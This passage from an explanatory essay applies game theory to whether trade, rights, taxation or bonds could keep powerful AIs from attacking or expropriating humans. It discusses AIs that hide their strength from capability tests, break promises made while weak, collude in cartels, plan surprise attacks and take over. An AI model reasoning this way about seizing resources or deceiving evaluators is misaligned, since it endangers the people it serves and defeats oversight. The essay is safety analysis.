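| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other side stays peaceful (5,000 instead of 3,000) or attacks (1,000 instead of 0). Both therefore attack, although both would be better off in peace. The model treats humanity as a single player, which leaves out a conflict of interest among humans. The company gets most of the benefit of shutting down its AI, but anyone might suffer if the AI fights back.

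Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only if the payoffs satisfy both sides. An AI that lets humans exploit it must get more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. A one-sided attack is worth 5,000 in total, which is enough for both. If it were worth only 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides. Humans also lose something with every concession, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will honor it.

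### What contracts would change

A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose ordinary contracts, in which people might, for example, sell an AI computing time in return for a vaccine. Whoever performs last can cheat if no court enforces the contract, as in the rose trade. In their example of a contract that a court does enforce, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the bargain and 2 if either breaks it, so both keep it.

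The AI would also need property rights, or its owner could take whatever it earned. It would need the right to sue people who harmed it or stole from it, or they could force it to work by threatening it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to privacy or a right to improve or copy themselves, because any of these could make an AI's strength harder to judge or let that strength grow suddenly.

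In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked why reputation wouldn't be enough without contracts. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with one another often, and that a complex economy needs courts. In this scheme, courts deter fraud within each deal. But the AI could attack the courts too, so only the prospect of future trade can deter it from seizing everything.

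Each round of honest trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 rounds each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides do better by continuing to trade.

Salib and Goldstein limit this conclusion to "moderately powerful" AIs, whose abilities are within a wide margin of human abilities. Humans can reliably control a weaker AI, so it poses little threat with or without rights. A much stronger one could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, and might not need anything from people. If that is the first kind of AI that people consider giving rights to, their decision makes no difference: "We are dead either way." But they think an AI could far exceed human abilities and still be only moderately powerful, as long as it would lose something in a war and people could still do useful work for it.

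They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between groups of people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups expected to go on living beside each other. The Dutch could replace the population of the Banda Islands, and trade gave them a reason to conquer the islands.

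### How patient would the AI have to be?

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only of a very patient AI. A gain of 3 in every round, starting now, has a present value of 3/(1 − δ). At a δ of 0.9995 this is 6,000, and the running total passes 5,000 after about 3,600 rounds. At a δ of 0.999 it is 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough. Trade beats a successful attack only if

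3/(1 − δ) > 5,000,

which means a δ above 0.9994.

How patient the AI must be depends on the length of a round. If rounds are daily, a δ of 0.9994 means that gains lose about 20% of their present value for each year of delay, so even a fairly impatient AI would prefer trade. If rounds are monthly, gains lose only 0.7% a year, and the AI would need extraordinary patience to prefer trade. An AI that made thousands of deals at once would gain more per round and could be less patient. The choice depends on how much trade earns in a year compared with how much an attack would capture. Salib and Goldstein chose both numbers for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

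The discount factor also accounts for the chance that trade will end. Even a perfectly patient AI would attack if it thought trade had more than a 0.06% chance of ending each round. To keep trading, it must expect at least 1,667 more rounds.

For trade to protect humans, the AI must expect to gain more from continued trade than from attacking at every point, not just at the start. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attacker's total is 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if the attack wiped out all its earlier earnings. A real AI would probably keep them. After 1,667 rounds it would have 5,001, and it could still attack and finish with 10,001. Their appendix makes the same assumption in a three-round example, where trade earns 4 a round and an attack leaves the attacker with 10 in total. Three rounds of trade then beat an attack by 12 to 10. If the attacker kept its earlier earnings, attacking in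 the last round would leave it with 18.

The AI would have more reason to keep the peace if the gains from trade grew over time. If they grow by 0.05% a round, trade at a δ of 0.999 is worth almost 6,000 instead of 3,000, and the AI prefers it to taking everything. If they grow as fast as the AI discounts them, their total value has no limit. Salib and Goldstein expect the returns from trade to become astronomical. But an AI that had captured the world's resources could also use them to produce more, so the value of taking everything might grow too. Growth therefore favours peace only if trading with people adds more than the AI could achieve by controlling all the resources itself.

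An AI that is more likely to win a conflict needs a higher δ to keep trading. Suppose victory is worth 10,000 and defeat nothing. An AI with an even chance of winning expects 5,000 from attacking, so a δ just above 0.9994 is enough to keep it trading. An AI that is 99% sure of winning expects 9,900 and needs a δ of 0.9997. At a δ of 0.9995, trade deters an AI from attacking only if its chance of winning is below 60%.

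Even if peace lasts, its terms may be poor for humans. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 2%, the AI would expect about 97% from fighting and humans about 1%. Some peaceful divisions would still be better for both, but they would give humans at most 3%.

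Peace also depends on what each side expects the other to do. If trade is worth 6,000 and the other payoffs stay the same, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to trade too, because it gets nothing if it trades and the other attacks. If trade is worth only 5,001, it has to be 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting rights early, while humans could still keep everything that AIs produce. Giving up some of that income would be a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate.

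It would also give companies little reason to build AIs that could leave and work for themselves. Salib suggested to Filan that an AI might owe its maker 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had earned a fixed maximum return. These payments would make trade less attractive to the AI. If they cut its gain from 3 to 2.4 a round, the δ it needs to prefer trade rises from 0.9994 to about 0.9995.

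### Would people still have anything to sell?

People could sell land or metals to an AI, but each sale happens only once. Salib and Goldstein accept that in the long run their argument depends on human work. They think an AI might pay people to work even if it could do every job better itself, because of comparative advantage, the principle that a task should go to whoever gives up least by doing it.

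Their example is Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower.

An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of computer chips or electricity than of time. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants above all to discover prime numbers. Any chip time it uses to steer a repair robot around its data centre is time it can't use to find primes. People don't need advanced chips to live, so the AI could hire them to do the repairs and save its chips for mathematics. But if the AI is limited by electricity instead, human workers use up the resource it needs most, since their food and homes take energy too. It would then do better to take the energy and let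 people starve.

Suppose a repair takes a person a day, or takes an AI an hour of chip time that is worth $200 to it. The AI will pay a person up to $200 to do the repair. If it learns to do the repair in a minute, it will pay at most $3.33. A person who needs $10 a day for food and shelter can't live on that, even though both sides would still gain from the deal. The limit would stay at $200 if chip time also became 60 times as valuable. Salib and Goldstein rely on something like this, because they expect a more capable AI to give up more whenever it diverts chips from its favourite work. Human pay therefore depends on whether an AI improves faster at its own work than at human jobs.

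Horses faced similar competition when engines took over much of their work. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. As the economic historian Gregory Clark notes, there was always some wage at which all of them could have stayed in work, but it wouldn't have paid for their feed. Salib agreed with Filan that nothing guarantees a living wage, and that a large surplus of workers could drive pay almost to zero. He also accepted that explaining a task to a person might take an AI more effort than doing it.

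Comparative advantage is a reason to prefer trading to being left alone, but one side might still gain more by robbing the other. Suppose an AI makes a profit of $50 a day from someone's work but could make $200 a day from the land and energy that keep that person alive. If seizing them costs little, the AI gains more by taking them than by trading.

An AI could also build robots to replace its human trading partners. Suppose a robot that does a person's job saves the AI 1 unit a round. At a discount factor δ of 0.9, the total savings are worth 10 units today, so the AI won't build a robot that costs 1,000. At 0.9995 they are worth 2,000, so it will. The patience that makes an AI value centuries of trade with people therefore also makes it more willing to invest in replacing them.

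Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AIs from improving at tasks that people still do best. An AI would obey as long as it could not escape the penalty and the penalty outweighed the benefit of improving. They add that AIs might pay to improve human abilities, as American firms invest in factories and skills overseas. An AI would probably do so only where improving people was cheaper than replacing them.

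### Why don't people trade with ants?

People who doubt that humans could trade with a far stronger AI often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Grace (2023) argues against the usual explanation that ants are too weak to have anything worth buying. Ants could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, mend cracks or chase other insects off crops. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, when a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Being able to kill ants doesn't let people force them to do any of this work.

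According to Grace, people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. An ant can't understand an offer and may not remember a promise for five minutes. But an AI could tell people what it wanted without sharing its most advanced ideas. Even being able to tell an ant "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful.

Critics reply that language isn't the only obstacle to trading with ants. Ants couldn't follow most instructions even if they heard them, and an AI might find people just as limited. It could also build machines to do people's jobs, whereas humans can't yet build a good substitute for an ant. Grace accepts part of this, agreeing that ants can do many things humans can't, while AI systems will probably eventually be able to do everything humans do. But AIs may become very powerful before then, in which case people would still have a few niches for a while.

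The treatment of domestic animals suggests that communication and usefulness don't guarantee good terms. A horse can learn commands and do valuable work, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds. Beekeepers feed and house their bees largely because they want honey and pollination. Being useful has kept horses and bees numerous but hasn't given them any say in how they are treated. An AI would find people harder to exploit because, unlike horses, they can refuse to work and can organize. Even so, the English East India Company underpaid the weavers of Bengal while depending on their work.

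### What if both sides can see the end coming?

Even profitable trade can collapse if one side expects to be in danger later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that rational states can nearly always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarizes his argument that they may still fight because each has private information about its strength and reason to misrepresent it, or because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

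Private information can make both sides too confident. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of everything, the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and humans think they have a 60% chance. The AI then expects to get 56% from war and humans expect 48%. These shares add up to 104%, so no settlement can give both sides as much as they expect from war. Salib told Filan that good tests of what AIs can do would help to prevent this. But an AI that recognised the tests could hide its strength, and would have a motive to do so if it was planning a surprise attack.

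Lack of trust can cause a war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is. Suppose there are 100 units to share each year. A war would permanently destroy 20% of them, and the winner would get the rest. Each side has an even chance of winning now, so each expects 40 units a year from fighting. Next year, the AI's chance of winning will be 95%. It could then expect 76 units a year from war and would accept no less in a deal. Humans could keep at most 24 a year, which is less than the 40 they expect from fighting now.

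At a δ of 0.99, attacking today is worth 4,000 to humans. Waiting is worth at most 2,476, even if the AI lets them have all 100 units this year, so they attack now. Both sides would do better if the AI kept a promise to give humans 41 units a year forever, but next year it would gain by breaking that promise. This is a commitment problem like the wholesaler's, except that it leads to war instead of a lost sale.

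Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in three situations that are usually treated separately, and each has a counterpart here:

- In a preventive war, a side attacks because it expects to become relatively weaker, as humans do in this example.
- In a pre-emptive attack, a side strikes because it fears losing the advantage of striking first. In Salib and Goldstein's table, that advantage is the difference between 5,000 and 0.
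- Two sides may also fight over something that would make one of them stronger in later bargaining. Filan gives the example of a person who sends an AI some chips in return for medical treatment, only for the AI to use them to prepare for war.

Trade can also break down without any change in strength. If both sides know that people will have nothing left to sell after a certain date, they will expect an attack then, which gives each side a reason to attack earlier. Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation in their model lasts only if the number of rounds has no fixed limit.

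When Filan asked how much to worry about this, Salib answered "medium worried". He argued that states and companies usually act as if their dealings could continue indefinitely. The United States could easily seize Guatemala's resources, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead because seizure would be costly and the trade should last. The United States also has allies, voters and laws to consider, so the example can't show that trade alone would restrain it.

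Salib mainly replied that comparative advantage makes the end of trade hard to predict, and said it matters that the end "not be obvious". Filan pointed out that people would then be safer if nobody investigated when trade would end, or at least if the AI never learned the answer. Such ignorance is unreliable protection against an AI that knows more than people do, because the AI would probably be the first to see that it no longer needed them.

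Salib also hopes people and AIs could use the early years of trade to make the later ones safer. An AI might agree to slower AI progress in return for keeping its rights. It would give up the chance of a larger gain later to reduce its risk of losing a war now, so an AI that expected to win easily would refuse.

An AI that expects to grow stronger has a reason to delay taking everything and to trade honestly in the meantime. Years of good conduct would then be weak evidence of what it would do once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that giving AIs rights could delay a war from a time when humans might have won it to a time when they had no chance. They answer that their model predicts a war anyway if AIs have no rights, and that the law could require AIs to report how they use computing power and punish them for building up their strength. Humans could also prepare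 to cripple chip production if an AI attacked, which would reduce what it could gain by attacking.

### Would an AI keep a promise made when it was weaker?

While people can still shut an AI down, they might agree to let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in return for a promise to leave them a good share of the universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the AI would break such a promise once it had nothing to gain by keeping it.

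Yudkowsky and Soares think people sometimes keep promises at their own expense because human ancestors dealt with the same partners again and again. A general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than a precise sense of when cheating would be noticed. They think training an AI is unlikely to produce the same general dislike. Even humans often break their promises once they become much stronger than the other side, as Europeans did when they broke treaties with Native Americans.

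A superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word either, because people could no longer punish it. In the honesty condition, u would be at least h, so patience would make no difference. Salib and Goldstein agree about an AI this powerful. The disagreement is mostly over how long people could still hurt AIs or be useful to them.

A sincere promise would not solve the problem, because people could not tell it from a false one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people in this position to someone offered a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so buying it makes sense only if it is at least 80% likely to work. A seller who can tell that the customer knows nothing about cars will offer a broken one. The same seller might be honest with a mechanic. An AI could offer people tools for checking its intentions, but they could not know whether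 the tools worked.

Two AIs might cooperate more easily if each could examine how the other makes decisions. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code is different, without repeated dealings or a court. But people can't read an AI's reasoning well enough to prove that it will cooperate, and they would have to predict the decisions of a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

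Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their promises, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. In the experiments with AI traders, GPT-4o was more honest than its incentives required, which offers some support for this view. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect such habits to fail in a superintelligence, which might feel no more bound by its earlier promises than an adult does by promises made at age four. Nobody can test that prediction yet, but honesty has already varied from one version of Claude to the next.

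## What could restrain an AI that humans cannot punish?

An AI that nobody can punish might still choose not to take everything, because plunder could deprive it of income it would otherwise collect for years. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) explores this possibility with models that remove people's defences one at a time. The AI in these models gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc, which people own, and it can either buy it or take it.

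| Situation | What restrains the AI | Best outcome for people |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish the AI | fines or limits on its computing power | it buys the zinc |
| The AI is too strong to punish but has rivals | people can leave | it takes a moderate share |
| One AI rules and nobody can leave | its stake in future output | it takes a moderate share as tax |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | people can refuse to produce | it pays in advance |

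The threat of punishment deters theft only if punishing costs people less than the theft would. If a theft would cost them 10 and punishing it would cost 6, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc instead. If the theft would cost them only 5, they will let it go, so the AI steals. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. An AI that knew the cost of enforcement could keep the loss from each theft just below it.

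### Escape to a rival AI

Now suppose no government can punish the AI, but it has equally strong rivals. Each AI can take what it likes within its own territory, and people can move part of their production to another AI's territory. Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything, T what it gains each round by taking a moderate amount, and s what it gets each round after people have left. Moderate taking is worth T/(1 − δ) in total, and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI holds back if

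δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose an AI can either take everything now, gaining 100 (S) and then 5 in each later period (s), or take a moderate 20 every period (T). Moderate taking is the better choice for the AI only if its discount factor, δ, is at least about 0.84. At a δ of 0.9, moderate taking is worth 200 and full theft 145. At 0.8, moderate taking is worth 100 and full theft 120, so the AI takes everything.

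This is the honesty condition when cheating is always detected. S replaces b, the payoff from cheating, and s replaces u, the outside option. But T, the payoff from stealing in moderation, replaces h, the payoff from honest trade. Thompson assumes that the AI gains less by buying zinc than by any of these kinds of theft, so it never buys zinc.

When Sicily raised its tariff, the Maghribis could protect themselves just by redirecting their shipments. People fleeing an AI might have to abandon their land and homes, and they would need a rival AI that let them in and took less from them. Thompson assumes that such a rival exists, perhaps one that wants less zinc or is more benevolent.

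### A ruler with a stake in output

People have nowhere to go if one AI is far stronger than the others or if all the AIs collude. For this case, Thompson borrows an argument about human rulers from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). "Roving bandits" who compete to steal leave people with no reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" who controls a territory does better by collecting taxes and keeping order, because he shares in whatever people produce. Olson calls this stake an encompassing interest.

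The same inequality applies, but s is now low because people who have lost everything produce less. With the numbers above, the AI taxes people if its δ is at least 0.84 and otherwise plunders them. Nothing people do in this model affects the outcome.

The tax rate that brings a ruler the most revenue can be very high. Suppose people would produce 100 without a tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces their output by 1. The AI collects most at a rate of 50%, when people produce 50 and it takes 25. They keep the other 25, a quarter of what they would have had without the AI. If people have to work no matter how little they keep, output falls less and the AI's best rate is higher. AcaWiki's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, a summary of Olson's article, says that a stationary bandit takes a very large share, which grows as his time horizon shortens.

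Thompson accepts that the argument extends to slavery. An AI that owned people would be a "rational slave-owner" and leave them enough to stay productive. It would have reason to avoid torturing them only to the extent that torture reduced their output, and no reason to feed people who consumed more than they produced. The crown in medieval England protected Jewish lenders because they were profitable to it, and turned on them when they apparently became less so.

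An AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing a tax schedule or capping its share, to encourage people to invest more. Thompson argues that the gains from this could make up for what the AI gives up. But people would have to believe in the limits, and nobody could enforce them. The AI would keep to them only while doing so was worth more to it than taking everything.

Thompson expects an AI to be patient because backups would free it from a natural lifespan. But even a ruler who could live forever has reason to plunder if he expects to lose power soon. Olson's rule is that such a ruler confiscates any asset worth more than the tax he expects to collect from it during his reign. If a factory is worth 100 and yields 20 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last four years will seize it, because he would collect only 80 in tax. An AI that expected a stronger model to displace it soon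 would have the same incentive.

Some researchers want to make AI safer by building AIs that care only about the near future, since these should be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson objects that if one became powerful anyway, it would have little reason to spare people for the sake of later income. This drawback matters only if the proposal fails, because its purpose is to stop AIs from gaining that much power.

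### Refusing to produce

In the last model, the AI has only one chance to take people's goods, perhaps because many AIs have a weak hold on the same people, so it has no stake in their future output. Thompson adapts Leeson's account of African villages that sold ivory and rubber on credit. People produce only enough to live on, and promise to supply zinc later if the AI pays now. A patient enough AI pays in advance, as a patient caravan did. A less patient one leaves people alone, and they stay poor.

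People's welfare doesn't always get worse from one model to the next here, although Thompson says it does. If the AI is patient enough to pay in advance, people get the full benefit of trade, which they never do under a ruler that taxes them. This is because an AI with a single chance has no reason to take only part of what it finds, and people can make robbery unprofitable by having almost nothing to steal.

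Having little to seize would be hard for a modern society, which has farmland, mines, power stations and computer chips that an AI could take at once. The villages Leeson studied had the same difficulty with people and livestock. Suppose trade is worth 6 to the AI, and a raid on people who have little except food is worth 3. If their land and power stations are worth another 5 to the AI, a raid yields 8, and even a perfectly patient AI prefers to raid.

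### Can the AI do without people?

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future. But this assumes that the AI wants something people will go on producing. Thompson expects this because of comparative advantage, but comparative advantage may not support a living wage and does not stop an AI from seizing the resources that people use.

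The tax model makes this assumption by setting s low. An AI that had seized people's land, energy and machines might run them itself. If it could produce 15 a round, rather than the 5 in the earlier example, it would prefer taxing people only if its δ were at least 0.94. If it could produce 19, its δ would have to be at least 0.99. At 20 or more, it would take everything, however patient it was.

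Beyond that point, patience makes taking everything more attractive. If the AI could produce 30 a round by itself, taking everything would be worth 370 to it at a δ of 0.9, compared with 200 from taxing people. At a δ of 0.99, the figures would be 3,070 and 2,000. A patient AI might therefore tax people moderately for years while it built the machines to replace them.

### Would rival AIs compete for people?

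Competition between AIs would protect people only if the AIs didn't agree to stop competing. Suppose two AIs each rule half of humanity, and each takes only 20 a round because it risks losing people to the other. If both agreed to take 40, nobody would gain by moving from one to the other. An AI that broke the agreement by taking slightly less might attract almost everyone and make 70 for one round, after which both would go back to 20. Each AI does at least as well by keeping the agreement if δ is at least 0.6. Any AI patient enough to refrain from plunder in the earlier example would therefore be patient enough to collude.

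The AI models in Andon Labs' business simulations often formed price-fixing cartels. They also broke their agreements repeatedly, which gives some reason to expect competition to survive. But their customers could freely choose between machines on the same street. AIs would find it easier to divide up customers who had to cross a border to reach another AI.

Rival AIs might also fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) show in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that if doing better than an opponent today brings a lasting advantage, war becomes more likely as the two sides value the future more. Suppose two AIs each earn 50 a year and spend 10 of it on defence against the other. A war would cost both a year's income, after which the winner would earn 100 a year and need no defences. With an even chance of winning, each expects 50 a year after a war, against 40 in peace.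 It will fight if its δ is above 0.8.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a similar prediction in a laboratory and found that conflict increased as the future became more important. So a patient AI could spare the people it taxes but attack its rivals, and the winner of such a war would rule people who could no longer leave for a rival.

### The fear of being next

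An AI might also hold back because of the risk from other AIs. Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that an AI built to make paperclips would have to acquire power before it could take everyone's resources. If it gave the task of acquiring power to another AI, it might lose control of that AI, so it might decide not to seek power. Thompson considers a harder case, in which the AI is strong enough to control any helpers. Gans's argument therefore applies only to an AI that hasn't solved the problem of controlling another AI, which its own makers also faced.

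*The case for AI property rights* gives a more general reason for restraint. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages and own property. They would then depend on secure property themselves. If some AIs expropriated humans, every AI would have to wonder whether it would be next. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights, Assadi's doesn't rely on human labour, so people could live on income from land and shares without doing any useful work.

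Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private owners and the state own property worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and Alaska couldn't stop them by force. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. People would work and invest less, so there would be less for anyone to buy.

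Suppose an AI owns property worth 100 and would gain another 5 by helping to seize humans' property. If taking part would raise its own risk of losing everything by more than about five percentage points, it does better to leave people alone. If people owned more, so that the AI would gain 50, the added risk would have to exceed 33 percentage points. By this reasoning, people are safest when they own too little to be worth the risk. Assadi does expect AIs to end up owning most of the world's property.

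How far the fear would spread is uncertain. Assadi cites Russia after the revolution, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%. But Russia was fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks had taken property from people whose work the economy needed. Taking it from people who no longer worked would be a narrower act. Italian merchants kept doing business in England while the crown was ruining its Jewish lenders, so an attack on one group doesn't always frighten others away.

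### Could AIs exclude humans alone?

Filan raised this problem with Assadi in episode 48 of AXRP, in February 2026. AIs could protect the property of everyone who does useful work and take property from everyone else, so an AI that still had a job would have no reason to feel threatened.

Assadi replied that most AIs will one day be obsolete too, and will still own what they have saved. They would not want to establish the rule that "he who does not work, neither shall he eat." Assadi considered that upgrades might keep AIs from becoming obsolete, but asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because their designers could plan for it.

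The most advanced AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagined that they did 60% of all work and weaker AIs did the other 40%. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans lose everything. If seizing people's property would yield 5 a round and the weaker AIs earn 40 a round, the strong AIs would leave people alone only if they expected the seizure to raise the weaker AIs' wages by more than an eighth. Filan added that the strong AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first, and that smaller models might always be better suited to simple jobs.

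Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would not see seizing humans' property as a threat to themselves. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the online supplement to their book, they point out that nobody regards a farmer as a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AIs could respect one another's property and ignore ours without contradiction. Human societies have drawn such lines even between people. In the American South, the law protected slave owners' property for generations and let them own other people.

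AIs might also have better ways to decide whether to trust one another than watching how each treats humans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. Humans couldn't take part in such agreements, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

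Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate so well. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and an AI that helped to build a joint enforcer could hide a flaw in it. More sophisticated parties also don't usually seize the property of less sophisticated ones. Amazon is far better at organising people than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his property. However, both are subject to a government, and AIs that nobody could punish would have no such restraint unless they imposed it on one another.

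Filan tests the argument more directly by comparing humans' treatment of animals. People who worry about AI have an obvious reason to set a good example in how the strong treat the weak, but Filan has the impression that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi replied that animals don't follow a rule against killing, so they can't expect its protection, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day judge them. Neither reply fully explains the behaviour of people whose job is to think about AI risk. The prospect of AIs treating them the same way may be too remote to change what they do.

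### Conquest and the Tasmanians

Assadi argues that even conquerors with much better technology seldom took everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. Assadi also describes how the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the people instead. This is Olson's argument in practice. Taxation worked because the Chinese could produce more as farmers than the Mongols could have made from the pasture.

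The United States took much more from Native Americans. Thomas Jefferson wanted them to adopt modern farming. Assadi thinks they might then have lived on about a tenth of their land and given up the rest in partly forced sales. The Cherokee adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one, but settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration sent the Cherokee to Oklahoma. Assadi calls this irrational because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises, which made later wars worse.

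If that is right, the prospect of losing trust did not prevent the expropriation. The Cherokee also had treaties with the federal government, so some inclusion in the stronger side's legal system wasn't enough to protect them. Even under Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational though not necessarily just, they would have lost most of their land.

Filan worried that one such breach could set off others. If 200 AIs each had an independent 0.5% chance of starting to expropriate people, the chance that at least one would start would be 63%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but hoped that other AIs would stop the offender, as the United States should have stopped the settlers.

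Tasmania is Assadi's closest example of a total expropriation that clearly benefited the conquerors. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies, possibly including fire-making, though scholars dispute this. Europeans arrived around 1800 and found no central authority to negotiate with. After years of killings on both sides, the British removed most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. Some descendants of Tasmanian women and European seal hunters survive.

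Assadi sees two differences between that case and the future of humans and AIs. The gap in technology between the two peoples was enormous from the start, and they had never shared a system of property. When Filan pointed out that AIs may eventually be that far ahead of humans, Assadi replied that by then both would have belonged to the same system for a long time. This depends on AIs improving gradually. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5–10%, partly because AIs would have to make such rapid progress without many new chips or much outside data.

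Assadi concedes that a single AI able to do everything for itself could expropriate everyone, as could a well-coordinated group of AIs that no longer needed the rest of the economy. Assadi personally guesses that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement is 5–10% if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the risk that remains with property rights comes from the case of a self-sufficient AI.

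Secure property would also leave people exposed to bad bargains. The forum post *on owning galaxies* argues that a far more intelligent AI could get people to sign away everything they own in legally binding contracts. AIs that controlled the government could also tax land so heavily that people who didn't work had to sell it. Other AIs would have little reason to fear for their own property, because people would have lost theirs through valid contracts or lawful taxes.

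## Can bonds, intermediaries or an AI of one's own make up for human weakness?

People don't have to rely on an AI's own reasons for restraint. Before trading, they can ask it to post a bond, which is money or property that it gives to a third party and forfeits if it cheats. They can also use an intermediary, keep the first deals small, or have their own AI check the other side's work.

### How large a bond?

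Let B be the size of the bond. It works like the court penalty F, except that nobody has to find the cheat or make it pay, because a third party already has the money. The honesty condition becomes

b − h ≤ q[B + δ(h − u)/(1 − δ)].

Suppose the wholesaler has h = 1, b = 3, u = 0.9 and δ = 0.9, and only one fraud in twenty is discovered, so q = 0.05. Without a bond, it gains 2 by cheating and expects to lose only 0.045. To keep it honest, B must be at least 39.1, about 39 times its honest gain from one round. If q rose to 0.5, a bond of 3.1 would be enough. A fairly small bond can therefore make up for a high outside option, but making up for poor detection takes a large one, and if q is zero no bond is large enough.

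Large bonds also burden honest traders. At this δ, a bond of 39 that earned no interest could cost the trader as much as 3.9 a round, nearly four times what it makes from honest trade. If the trader wrongly lost its bond once in 400 rounds, that alone would cost it about 0.1 a round on average. That is all it gains by dealing with these customers instead of taking its outside option, so it would leave.

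An agent with many deals open at once could post a smaller bond for each. Suppose it has 1,000 deals and forfeits a single bond if anyone catches it cheating in any of them. It could gain 2,000 by cheating in all of them, but somebody would almost certainly notice at least one fraud. A bond of 2,000, or 2 per deal, is then enough to deter it. This assumes that each fraud has an independent chance of being noticed, which may not hold, because a trick that one customer can't recognise may fool all the rest.

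A strong trader may willingly post a bond to get better terms. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) calls such pledges hostages and treats them as a way to support exchange. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) models a buyer who may cancel an order after the supplier has paid for special equipment.

Suppose the supplier must first spend 15 on equipment that is useless for other customers, then 20 to make the goods. By the time production is due to start, the goods may be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. If the buyer can cancel freely, the supplier has to charge 50 to break even, and the buyer cancels half the time. If the buyer forfeits 15 to the supplier whenever it cancels, the supplier can break even by charging 35. The buyer then takes the goods whenever they are worth more than the 20 they cost to make, and its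 average gain rises from 12.5 to 17.

A hostage can also compensate the victim and reveal something about the trader who offers it, as Raub (2009) explains in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*. The hostage doesn't have to be money. Raub cites Thomas Schelling's example of a kidnapper who would like to release his captive but fears the captive will go to the police. The captive can confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he went to the police. An AI could likewise pledge anything valuable to it, such as computing power.

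### Who should hold the bond?

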